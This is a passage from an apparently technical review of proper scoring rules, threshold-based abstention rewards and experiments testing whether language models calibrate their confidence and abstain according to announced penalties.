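For a given *p* this is a straight line in *q*, so the best report is at one end of the scale, 100% when *p* is above 0.5 and 0% when *p* is below 0.5. The ideal model reports 0%, 100% and 100% on the three questions of the running example. A report of 0% earns 0 whether the answer is right or wrong, while a report of 100% earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. This is in effect the three-outcome reward with λ = 1, with 0% standing for "I don't know", so the observer learns exactly as much as before.

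For a rule to reward honesty, slightly raising an honest report must gain as much on average as it loses. So *q* *f*′(*q*) + (1 − *q*) *g*′(*q*) must be zero at every *q*, where *f*′ and *g*′ are the rates at which the rewards for right and wrong answers change with the report. At a report of 90%, a slight increase must therefore lower the reward for a wrong answer nine times as much as it raises the reward for a right one. At 50%, the two changes must be equal in size. Under the linear rule they are equal in size at every report, so the rule meets this condition only at 50%.

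Fang and colleagues make this mistake in *REHEARSE*, which describes a "symmetric linear" rule as strictly proper. The paper compares this rule with its own logarithmic one. The linear rule pays *q* − 1/*k* for a right answer and −(*q* − 1/*k*) for a wrong one, where *k* is the number of options, so its expected value is (2*p* − 1)(*q* − 1/*k*). Subtracting 1/*k* changes where the score is zero but not its slope, so the best report is still at one end of the permitted range, which here runs from 1/*k* to 99%. With four options and *p* = 0.55, an honest report has an expected score of 0.03, while a report of 99% has one of 0.074. With *p* = 0.45, an honest report has an expected score of −0.02, while the lowest permitted report, 25%, has one of 0.

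The error does not affect the paper's main results, which use the logarithmic rule, and the proof for that rule is sound. Fang and colleagues also compared the two rules on two models and two sets of questions, and found that the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy differed by only about 0.01. This is weak evidence that properness hardly matters, because the scores never train the model. The model plays 50 rounds of a confidence game and afterwards has a record of them in its prompt, with running comments such as "You are currently overconfident." Those comments could improve its reports under either rule.

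### Averaging three-outcome rewards over every threshold

A three-outcome reward shows only whether *p* is above or below one threshold. A grader that could ask the same question at every threshold would find *p* itself, and with a stated number it needs only one response. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to derive a scoring rule in three steps.

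1. For a threshold *t*, let a right answer pay +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1. The formula (*b* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*) then gives 2*t*/2 = *t*, so answering is better exactly when *p* is above *t*.
2. The model writes an answer and a report *q*. If *q* is at least *t*, the grader treats the response as an answer. If *q* is below *t*, the grader treats it as an abstention.
3. The grader averages the resulting reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each.

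The thresholds up to *q* make up a share *q* of the whole, and at each of them the response earns +1 or −1. At the thresholds above *q* it earns 2*t* − 1, and the integral of 2*t* − 1 from *q* to 1 is *q* − *q*². A right answer therefore earns

*q* + (*q* − *q*²) = 2*q* − *q*²,

and a wrong one earns

−*q* + (*q* − *q*²) = −*q*².

Since 2*q* − *q*² equals 1 − (1 − *q*)², the average is 1 minus the Brier penalty for a right answer and 0 minus the Brier penalty for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues arrived at the same reward by adding a Brier score to the usual reward for correctness.

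The expected reward is 2*pq* − *q*², or *p*² − (*q* − *p*)², which is highest at *q* = *p*. For an answer with *p* = 0.7, an honest report has an expected reward of 0.49, and a report of 0.9 has an expected reward of 0.45. The table shows where the difference comes from. At each threshold, answering has an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

| Threshold *t* | Reward for abstaining | Expected reward, *q* = 0.7 | Expected reward, *q* = 0.9 |
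|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.40 (answers) | 0.40 (answers) |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 (answers) | 0.40 (answers) |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 (abstains) | 0.40 (answers) |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 (abstains) | 0.40 (answers) |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 (abstains) | 0.90 (abstains) |

The two reports lead to the same decision except at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, where the inflated report makes the model answer even though abstaining would have a higher expected reward. The loss at such a threshold is 2(*t* − 0.7), and integrating it from 0.7 to 0.9 gives 0.04, the whole difference between 0.49 and 0.45. An understated report instead makes the model abstain where it should have answered.

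So the report works as a standing instruction for a series of decisions, and reporting honestly gets every one of them right. In a passage that Sono reprints, Savage had already made the general point that people have no incentive to announce false probabilities if they know that someone will use the announced probabilities to choose an act for them.

The link also runs from proper rules back to thresholds. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proves that a single method of comparing forecasters covers all proper scoring rules and all simple two-decision problems, including the choice between answering and abstaining. If the grader puts weight *w*(*t*) on each threshold *t*, the curvature *V*″(*p*) of Savage's curve equals 2*w*(*p*). The curvature for any smooth proper rule therefore gives the weight on each threshold. The rest of the reward is one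 fixed amount for every right answer and another for every wrong one. These amounts do not depend on *q*, so they do not change the best report. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove a version of this equivalence for the rewards used with language models.

Unlike a three-outcome reward, the averaged reward requires an answer to mark every time. Savage worried about a geologist whose advice decides whether a company drills a well. If the geologist advises against it, nobody learns whether there was oil, and no scoring rule can be applied. "I don't know" likewise leaves a grader with no answer to mark. Under the averaged reward, a model therefore has to give an answer even when *p* is 0.05, and express its doubt in the confidence it reports.

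### The weight on each threshold

Wu and colleagues note that the averaged rule is strictly proper if every threshold has positive weight. If the grader used only thresholds between 0.5 and 1, however, reports of 10% and 45% would both count as abstentions at every threshold and earn the same reward, so the reward would not encourage the model to distinguish them. Putting all the weight on one threshold gives the three-outcome reward. Certainty-based marking, which has three levels, is equivalent to putting weight only on 2/3 and 0.8.

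In practice, a model that writes whole percentages still has a finite menu of 101 reports, but it loses little precision. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a misreport depends only on its size, so a model limited to evenly spaced reports picks the one nearest to *p*, and with whole percentages it is never off by more than half a percentage point. Healy cites a theorem that the Brier score and its rescalings are the only proper rules with this property. Under the logarithmic score, a model limited to multiples of ten would write 90% even at *p* = 0.99, because a report of 100% carries a 1% risk of an infinite penalty.

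Uneven weights give other rules. Wu and colleagues also try a density proportional to 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), a Beta distribution with both parameters at zero, which piles weight up near 0 and 1. Its total is infinite, so they cut it off at a small distance ε from each end. The average then becomes a form of the logarithmic score:

- a right answer earns ln(*q*/ε) / ln((1 − ε)/ε);
- a wrong answer earns ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − ε)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε).

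With ε = 0.01, the payments range from −1 to +1. A model with *p* = 0.9 that reports 99% loses about 0.031 on average, roughly four times what it would lose with equal weights. But a model with *p* = 0.5 that reports 59% loses about 0.004, less than half what it would lose with equal weights. This rule suits a developer who cares more about the difference between 90% and 99% than about the difference between 50% and 59%.

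At a single threshold, multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the best choice. But when the grader averages over thresholds, the scale of the payments also affects the weighting, because thresholds with larger payments count for more. In the standard form, with payments of 1, 0 and −*t*/(1 − *t*), the gap between right and wrong is 2 at *t* = 0.5 and 100 at *t* = 0.99. Tan and colleagues average these payments over equally weighted thresholds and find that a right answer earns *q* and a wrong one earns *q* + ln(1 − *q*).

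This rule corrects the linear rule's penalty. Right answers still earn *q*, but a wrong answer at 90% now loses 1.40 instead of 0.90, and a wrong answer at 50% loses only 0.19 instead of 0.50. The rule is strictly proper, so an ideal model with *p* = 0.7 reports 70%. Compared with reporting 70%, that model would lose 0.13 on average by reporting 90% and 0.05 by reporting 50%, whereas with the Brier score it would lose 0.04 either way. Tan and colleagues say that such a rule has an "underconfidence bias", because overstating by a given amount loses more than understating by the same amount. The bias has no effect on an ideal maximiser, but it could affect a model that can't report *p* exactly.

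### The random-price method

Experimental economists have long used a version of the averaging argument that needs no algebra. In 1964 Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed measuring what an object is worth to its owner by asking for the lowest price the owner would accept and then drawing a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the stated one, the owner sells at the drawn price. The stated price affects whether the sale happens but not the sale price, so the owner does best to state the true value.

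Healy describes the version for probabilities as a list of 100 rows. On each row, a person chooses between option A, which pays $8 if the event occurs, and option B, which pays $8 with a stated chance that rises from 1% on the first row to 100% on the last. A person who states *q* gets A on the rows up to *q* and B on the rest, and the experimenter pays out one row at random. A false report gives the person the worse option on some rows without improving any others.

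Option B is an abstention with a fixed value, and the row number is the threshold. Measured in prizes, the average payment is ½(1 − (*x* − *q*)²) + ½*x*, where *x* is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives *x* − (*x* − *q*)², the reward Wu and colleagues obtain by averaging. Making some rows more likely than others has the same effect as weighting thresholds unevenly.

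A developer could train a model on the random version by drawing one threshold after each response. The expected reward would be the same, but the reward would vary more. A right answer with a report of 70% earns 0.91 under averaging. With a single draw, it would earn 1 in 70% of cases and between 0.4 and 1 in the rest. Since the grader can calculate the average exactly, there is little reason to add that noise.

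### Evidence from people

Savage pointed out that an ideal respondent gives the same reports under every proper rule, even if the payments are tiny. Any reason to prefer one proper rule to another must therefore come from how real respondents differ from the ideal, and experiments on people have found some large differences.

Attitudes to risk were the first suspected cause of distorted reports. A proper rule rewards honesty in someone who maximises the expected payment, but a cautious person might accept a slightly lower average payment to avoid a bad outcome. Under the Brier score, they would do this by moving their report towards 50%, where the payment is the same whether or not the event happens. Savage feared that high stakes would make such distortions worse, and hoped that small or purely symbolic payments would be enough. Another remedy is the binarized scoring rule, which uses the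 score as the chance of winning a fixed prize. Because the only possible results are the prize or nothing, anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report honestly, however cautious they are.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report honestly when doing so gives them the best chance of a prize. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a computer would pick a red urn instead of a blue one, for example 3 in 10, and then asked them how likely red was. The correct answer was the number they had been given. A report of *q* gave a 1 − (1 − *q*)² chance of $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − *q*² chance if it was blue. All the students were told that honest reporting gave them the best chance of the prize. The versions of the experiment differed in how much they revealed about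 the payments, and around 60 students took part in each.

| What students saw | False reports, all | False reports when the true figure was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures for the payments | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Giving students details of a payment scheme designed to encourage honesty therefore roughly doubled the rate of false reports. The average false report was off by about 17 percentage points. When the true figure was not 50%, over half of the false reports in the first group lay between it and 50%. In another version, students gradually learned about the payments from feedback, and their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*,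 which reanalyses the original data, confirms that reports were pulled towards 50%.

Caution about risk does not explain the pattern, because the students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. Misreporting lowered the chance of winning only slightly, which probably contributed. For a student who knows that the chance of red is 80%, reporting 70% instead raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue, and lowers it from 96% to 91% if the urn is red. The first change looks much bigger than the second, but red is four times as likely, so the overall chance falls from 84% to 83%. Some students wrote afterwards that they had kept to 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize.

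Paying people by a complex rule may work no better than simply asking them. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarizes an online experiment by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon that compared the binarized rule and the random-price method with unpaid questions. The paid methods did not always produce better data, despite their theoretical advantages.

Risk aversion has no direct counterpart in a trained model, because training that raises the average reward gives a gain of 0.1 and a loss of 0.1 equal weight. But a developer who finds the logarithmic penalty too harsh and limits it to −2 accidentally distorts the incentive much as a curved utility for money would. At *p* = 0.8, an honest report then has an expected score of −0.50, but a report of 100% has one of −0.40, because the model loses nothing when it is right and only 2 when it is wrong. Wu and colleagues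 avoid this by instead limiting the report to the range from ε to 1 − ε, which keeps honesty optimal within that range.

Misunderstanding the payments is also less of a concern for a model whose prompt doesn't describe them. Training makes well-scored reports more probable whether or not the model works out why they scored well. A model that reads the scoring rule in its prompt is more like the students who saw the figures. Because it learned from text that people wrote, it might distort its reports as the students did, but an experiment on students can't show whether it does.

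A model, like any other respondent, loses little expected reward by slightly misreporting its confidence, because the loss depends on the scoring rule and not on the respondent. Suppose an answer has probability *p* = 0.7 of being right, and the model reports 70% confidence in some sampled responses and 80% in others. Under correctness minus the Brier penalty, the higher report earns 0.05 more if the answer is right and 0.15 less if it is wrong. The honest report earns only 0.01 more on average, and it would take roughly 340 such questions for that advantage to reach twice its standard error.

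## Telling the model the threshold

A fixed three-outcome reward reveals only one threshold because the grader uses the same rewards for every question. A grader can learn more by varying the rewards and telling the model each time what they are. Each reply still shows only which side of one threshold *p* is on, but replies at different thresholds can narrow the range in which *p* can lie. Suppose the grader asks the second question of the running example twice, first with the threshold at 0.5 and then at 0.75. A model that maximises reward answers the first time and abstains the second, so its *p* must lie between 0.5 and 0.75.

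The grader has to announce the error penalty as well as vary it. If it drew the penalty at random and kept it secret, the model could only respond to the average penalty and would again use a single cutoff.

### Narrowing the range by halving

The efficient way to choose thresholds is to set each new one at the midpoint of the remaining range. The table shows four rounds of this for the three questions in the running example.

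| *p* | *t* = 0.5 | Second threshold | Third threshold | Fourth threshold | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | abstains | 0.25: answers | 0.375: answers | 0.4375: answers | 0.4375 to 0.5 |
| 0.55 | answers | 0.75: abstains | 0.625: abstains | 0.5625: abstains | 0.5 to 0.5625 |
| 0.95 | answers | 0.75: answers | 0.875: answers | 0.9375: answers | 0.9375 to 1 |

Four replies are enough to tell all three questions apart, and seven locate *p* to within one percentage point. A grader would need 127 thresholds fixed in advance to match the precision of seven rounds of halving.

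The method requires decisions that are monotone in *t*, meaning that a model that abstains at one threshold must also abstain at every higher one. If it abstains at 0.5 and answers at 0.75, no single value of *p* fits both replies. A single wrong reply also sends the search into a half that doesn't contain *p*, and later replies can't correct this. If one reply in ten is wrong, a search of seven replies ends in the right place less than half the time. The model must also have the same answer in mind each time, because each answer to a question has its own *p*.

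Monotone decisions are not enough, because a model that always abstains is perfectly monotone. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives the other conditions: abstaining must be an available reply, the model must compare the threshold with a probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability.

Halving also lets a model that plans ahead earn more by understating its confidence. Take the question with *p* = 0.55, rewards of 1, 0 and −λ, and two rounds. An honest model answers at *t* = 0.5, which earns 0.10 on average, and abstains at 0.75, which earns nothing. A model that instead abstains at 0.5 gets a second round at *t* = 0.25, where an error loses only 1/3 and answering earns 0.40 on average. This incentive disappears if the grader fixes the thresholds beforehand, or if training credits each reply only with its own reward.

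### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues propose that developers reform how they test models by announcing the scoring rule. They call a question *open rubric* if it tells the test-taker how the grader will score errors and abstentions. They argue from the fact that the harm an error does depends on the context. An invented expansion of an acronym, for example, does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. If a test hides the penalty, the model has to guess how heavily the grader penalizes errors, and a model that guesses wrong looks overconfident or timid even if its estimate of *p* is perfect.

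The grader can either subtract λ for an error and give nothing for abstaining, or give *t* = λ/(1+λ) for abstaining and nothing for an error. These two forms of the rule differ only by a shift and a rescaling of the rewards, so they have the same threshold. For example, a penalty of 3 is equivalent to 75% credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prefer the credit version because the best strategy is easier to see. With 75% credit for abstaining, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

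An open rubric can also instruct models to guess, so that differences in how often they abstain don't distort comparisons of accuracy. When the prompt said nothing about scoring, GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. When told never to abstain, it left only 1.5% of questions unanswered, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%.

Some existing tests penalize errors at one fixed rate. Kalai and colleagues mention a "net score" of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which Anthropic used in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions that the testing firm Artificial Analysis published in 2025, also scores +1, 0 and −1. This scoring sets the threshold at 0.5 for every question, so it can't show whether a model adapts to the stakes. It also combines how often a model answers with how often its answers are right. A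 model that answers every question and gets 60% right scores 0.20 per question, as does one that answers a quarter of the questions and gets 90% of those right.

### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They mainly wanted to see which kind of test would encourage developers to adopt a simple remedy for hallucination. The remedy is to generate two responses, ask the same model whether they agree, and abstain if they don't.

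All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. The table gives the average score per question when an error costs 1 point.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, so it partly worked as intended. The consistency check improved results further, which means the models were still giving answers that a second attempt would have cast doubt on.

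At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, and would have done better by never answering. If a fraction *a* of a model's answers are right, it scores an average of 4*a* − 3 per answer when the penalty is 3 and 10*a* − 9 when it is 9. The negative scores therefore mean that fewer than 75% of the answers were right when the prompt asked for answers only above 75% confidence, and fewer than 90% were right when it asked for 90%. An ideal maximiser couldn't score below zero over many questions, because it answers only when *p* is above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues call the result strong overconfidence, but it could also arise in a model that estimates *p* fairly well and applies a lower threshold than the stated one. A total score doesn't distinguish these two explanations.

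For the same reason, these results don't show that anyone could recover *p* by repeated questioning. Recovering it would require each question to switch from answered to unanswered only once as *t* rises, but the totals could rise steadily even if many individual questions switched back and forth.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. They say such tests could also measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be, a judgment that an open rubric supplies. They also note that sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining leaves no place for a hedged reply such as "I would guess", and that the comparison between models is uncontrolled because each ran at its default settings.

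### Do prompted models respond to the size of the stakes?

Other studies of large models found that they responded much less. *Honesty over Accuracy* told 11 frontier models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, allowed them to abstain, and asked them to maximise their expected score. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time, whatever the penalty. With a penalty of 100, a model that is right on 90% of questions and wrong on the rest loses an average of 9.1 points per question.

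In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same flat pattern for penalties between 0.1 and 100. They also asked the models to state their confidence and applied the threshold λ/(1+λ) to that number themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the high-penalty score of all ten models in their main comparison, although every score stayed below zero. For GPT-5-nano, the score adjusted for the size of the penalty rose from −0.688 to −0.004. The stated confidence therefore contained information that the models did not use in their own decisions. Instructing the models to use their stated confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

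*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) compared prompts with and without the scoring rule and found that stating the rule raised scores when the penalty for errors was high but not when it was low. This is what one would expect if mentioning a penalty makes a model more cautious in general, since extra caution raises scores only when the penalty is high.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a prompt-only study, points to the same explanation. Its prompt combined a request for a stated confidence, the points for each outcome, and five principles about truthfulness and responsibility. After each abstention, the researchers asked the model for its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. Most of the experiments used GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts. The standard points were +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for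 abstaining, which puts the threshold at 0.70.

Announcing the points changed the model's behavior. Removing them from the prompt raised coverage from 56% to 76% and the share of given answers that were wrong from 36% to 43%. The effect of the point amounts was stranger, as the next table shows. "Right answers given" is the share of the model's right answers, including best guesses made after abstaining, that it gave without abstaining first.

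| Points for right, wrong, abstaining | Threshold | Wrong among answers given | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 0.70 | 41.8% | 90.0% |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 0.01 | 44.5% | 94.2% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 0.99 | 42.5% | 90.6% |
| +1, −1, +40 | always abstain | 28.5% | 67.7% |

Multiplying the error penalty by a hundred hardly changed GPT-5 mini's answers, although a model maximising points would then have answered only when nearly certain. Raising the points for abstaining to 40 had a large effect, but the model still answered far too often. It should never have answered, because abstaining then scored more than a right answer. The model seems to have treated the points as a hint about whether the user welcomes abstention. An observer who varied only the error penalty and assumed that the model was maximising points would draw badly wrong conclusions about *p*.

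Models may still have a usable sense of confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured four models' confidence on multiple-choice questions and found that it predicted when the models would abstain on the same questions. In Gemma 3 27B, they also altered the internal activity associated with confidence. Boosting it made the model abstain less, and suppressing it made the model abstain more.

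In another experiment, they prompted the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and give it only if the rating was above a stated threshold. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not at the right rate. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. Each question had four options and one right answer, so the most likely option always had at least a 25% chance of being right, and abstaining at that threshold was never the better choice.

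### Checking each question at several thresholds

Moon ran the test that repeated questioning depends on, using 12 small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) taken from three stages of training in each of four model families. Moon used the wording of Kalai and colleagues and, on some runs, added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 factual questions.

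| Prompt | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Mentioning a rule raised abstention, and the added line raised it a great deal, but raising the threshold did not. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points between *t* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.9. The 91% abstention rate doesn't show that the models were responding to the threshold, because the rate was about the same at every threshold and more than half as high with no threshold.

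Moon then followed individual questions across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. On average, 13.5% of questions had at least one reversal, in which the model abstained at one threshold and answered at a higher one. The share ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% depending on the version. Noise in the decisions could explain some reversals, and a stated threshold might itself change how sure a model is. Either way, the number that halving would produce for such a question wouldn't be the model's *p*.

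Estimating *p* is only part of the difficulty. In another test, Moon showed the models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was right, stated the scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On Moon's measure of responsiveness to *t*, where 0 means ignoring *t* and 1 means following the rule exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. Yet when they had to judge their answers without being given a probability, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. These two models are evidently better at comparing two given numbers than at comparing a threshold with their own confidence.

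### Training on announced thresholds

If models don't follow thresholds from instructions alone, they might learn to when rewarded for it. Wu and colleagues tried this before turning to the averaged reward described earlier. For every training problem, they drew *t* at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and scored the response with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, every ten steps up to step 60.

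The trained model refused about equally often whatever the threshold in the prompt. At *t* = 0, where it should always have answered, it refused so often that its accuracy tended to fall below that of a model trained on ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. At *t* = 1, where it should have answered only if certain, it still gave wrong answers. Wu and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary and blame the noise that random thresholds add to training.

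A single compromise cutoff would produce too much refusal at one end and too little at the other. *Honesty over Accuracy* offers clearer evidence of such a compromise. It trained one Qwen3.5-4B model on mathematics problems with a stated penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. A policy that ignores the stated penalty in effect faces the average penalty, 3.6, so its best cutoff is 3.6/4.6, or about 0.78. The trained model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest stated penalty to the highest, compared with a span of 34 points across models trained separately on each penalty. A model trained on a constant penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained on varying penalties.

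Wu and colleagues spread *t* evenly between 0 and 1, which tilts the compromise heavily towards not answering. The average penalty, *t*/(1 − *t*), is then infinite, because thresholds very close to 1 carry enormous penalties. A policy that ignored *t* and maximised the raw reward would therefore never answer unless it was certain. They trained with GRPO, whose usual rescaling of rewards would weaken the largest penalties, but a policy that ignores *t* would still have one cutoff for all thresholds.

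Separate training runs don't always give fine control either. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) used the reward scheme from *TruthRL* and raised the reward for abstaining in steps from −1 to 0. Coverage fell abruptly when this reward rose from −1 to −0.9, which raises the threshold from 0 to only 0.05. Coverage then stayed within a narrow range as the threshold rose to 0.5.

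### A control whose reward ignored the threshold

Terven and colleagues added a comparison that the other training studies lack. They trained Qwen3-14B on 504 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in the prompt, then tested it at 0.65 and 0.85, two thresholds not used in training. At threshold *t*, a right answer earned 1 − *t*, a wrong one lost *t*, and abstaining earned 0. These are the standard rewards multiplied by 1 − *t*. They ran each of four training recipes with three random seeds, for 12 runs in total.

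The two most relevant recipes both showed the model every question at all three thresholds. The first based the reward on the threshold in the prompt, while the second always based it on 0.75, regardless of the threshold in the prompt. If rewarding a model for following the threshold teaches it to do so, the first recipe should produce a stronger response to *t*.

Raising *t* from 0.65 to 0.85 on 2,000 test questions cut coverage by only 2.03 percentage points under the first recipe and 2.23 points under the second. This small response evidently doesn't require a reward that depends on *t*. On a smaller panel of 200 questions, the model's decisions also changed little across a wider range of *t*.

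| Coverage at stated *t* | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.0% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| Reward follows *t* | 29.8% | 30.8% | 30.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 24.5% |
| Reward fixed at 0.75 | 46.3% | 47.3% | 47.5% | 45.3% | 43.7% | 43.0% |

Training with the reward that followed *t* made the model far more cautious and raised its average score on the 2,000 questions from −0.141 to 0.009, just above the zero it would get by never answering. Nearly all the improvement came from a general shift towards abstaining.

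The other two recipes gave each question a single threshold, and training compared each response with three others in one recipe and seven in the other. None of the three planned comparisons between recipes gave a clear result. The reward that followed *t* scored 0.036 higher than the fixed one on average, but the 99% interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084, and the fixed reward scored higher in one of the three seeds. With so few seeds, a real benefit could have gone undetected.

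### Why centring can remove the cost of errors

Terven and colleagues point out that the threshold can disappear from the training signal even when it is in the reward, because centring subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group. Suppose all eight responses to a question are answers, three right and five wrong. At *t* = 0.65, the right ones earn 0.35 and the wrong ones −0.65. At *t* = 0.85, they earn 0.15 and −0.85. Every reward drops by 0.20, so the differences between them stay the same as at *t* = 0.65, and the same as under accuracy-only reward.

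The threshold matters only if the group contains both answers and abstentions. If one of the five wrong answers becomes "I don't know", the reward for abstaining is 0.22 above the mean reward of the other seven responses at *t* = 0.65 and 0.42 above it at *t* = 0.85, so a higher threshold reinforces abstaining more strongly. But a model that abstains on a question 5% of the time will produce no abstentions in about two groups of eight out of three.

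Writing the reward as 1, 0 and −λ doesn't solve the problem. A larger λ widens the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers and so makes the update bigger, but in a group without abstentions the update still only favours right answers over wrong ones. Terven and colleagues don't claim that this explains their results. The untrained model left about a fifth of the test questions unanswered, so some of its training groups must have included both answers and abstentions.

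### Applying the threshold outside the model

Terven and colleagues got clearer results by taking the decision to abstain away from the answering model. They left Qwen3-14B unchanged and had it answer every question. A separately trained copy, the selector, judged whether each answer was right, and a rule released the answer only if its estimated probability of being right was above *t*. To train the selector, they generated four answers to each of 2,000 questions and labelled them by matching against accepted answers. They used another 500 questions to turn the selector's scores into probabilities.

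They compared the selector with a filter that needs less computation. The filter prompts the original model to judge whether its answer is true and uses the relative probabilities of "True" and "False" as the score, adjusted on the same 500 questions. Averaged over the two test thresholds, the selector released answers to 30.9% of the TriviaQA questions and the filter to 20.2%. Of the answers released, 14.5% of the selector's were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the filter's. The selector's average score was 0.0183 higher, with a 99% interval from 0.0104 to 0.0259. Training the three selectors took under 2 hours in total, while the 12 reinforcement learning runs took almost 24.

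The selector's coverage on the 200-question panel fell from 45.7% at *t* = 0.60 to 1.3% at *t* = 0.95. Coverage can't rise with *t*, because the rule compares a fixed number with the threshold. An observer who has that number doesn't need to ask the same question at several thresholds.

The guarantee doesn't extend to accuracy. Terven and colleagues used the selector without readjusting it on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. It still scored higher than the filter, at −0.012 against −0.031, but never answering would have beaten both. In Moon's test, a filter of the same kind, adjusted on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA at *t* = 0.75, answered 29% of the questions and also scored below zero.

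Grading errors may explain part of the apparent failure on NQ-Open. Terven and colleagues rechecked 150 responses. ChatGPT proposed a label for each, and one person reviewed every label. Of the 62 responses that the automatic grader had marked wrong, 40 were right, 19 were wrong and 3 were unclear. The recheck found no errors in the 64 marked right or the 24 marked as abstentions. These figures don't give an error rate for the whole test, because the researchers deliberately oversampled some kinds of response. Correcting the checked responses barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA, which became 0.0180. On NQ-Open, it raised the selector's score to −0.004, with an interval that includes zero. Most responses remain unchecked, so the selector's true score there could be positive or negative.

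### Large prompted models and small trained ones

The frontier models in the SimpleQA study responded to announced thresholds without special training, while smaller models trained on announced thresholds barely responded to them. Model size may explain part of the difference, but the studies also differ in other ways.

One difference between the studies is how much the models could reason before answering. Kalai and colleagues ran reasoning models at their default settings, so the models could consider an answer, estimate how likely it was to be wrong, and compare that estimate with the stated rule. Terven and colleagues switched off extended thinking and limited responses in training to 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, so their model had to make that comparison before writing its first word. But reasoning can't be enough to make a model follow the stated rule, since *Honesty over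 Accuracy* found that reasoning models were among the least responsive to penalties.

The kind of question may also matter. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and a model may be able to tell that a name or a date is unfamiliar. A model that has worked through a mathematics problem has reasoning to support its answer, even if both are wrong. The wording is a less likely explanation. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold directly, while *Honesty over Accuracy* gave a penalty from which the model had to work out the threshold. But a small test by Kalai and colleagues suggested that penalties worked about as well as credit for abstaining.

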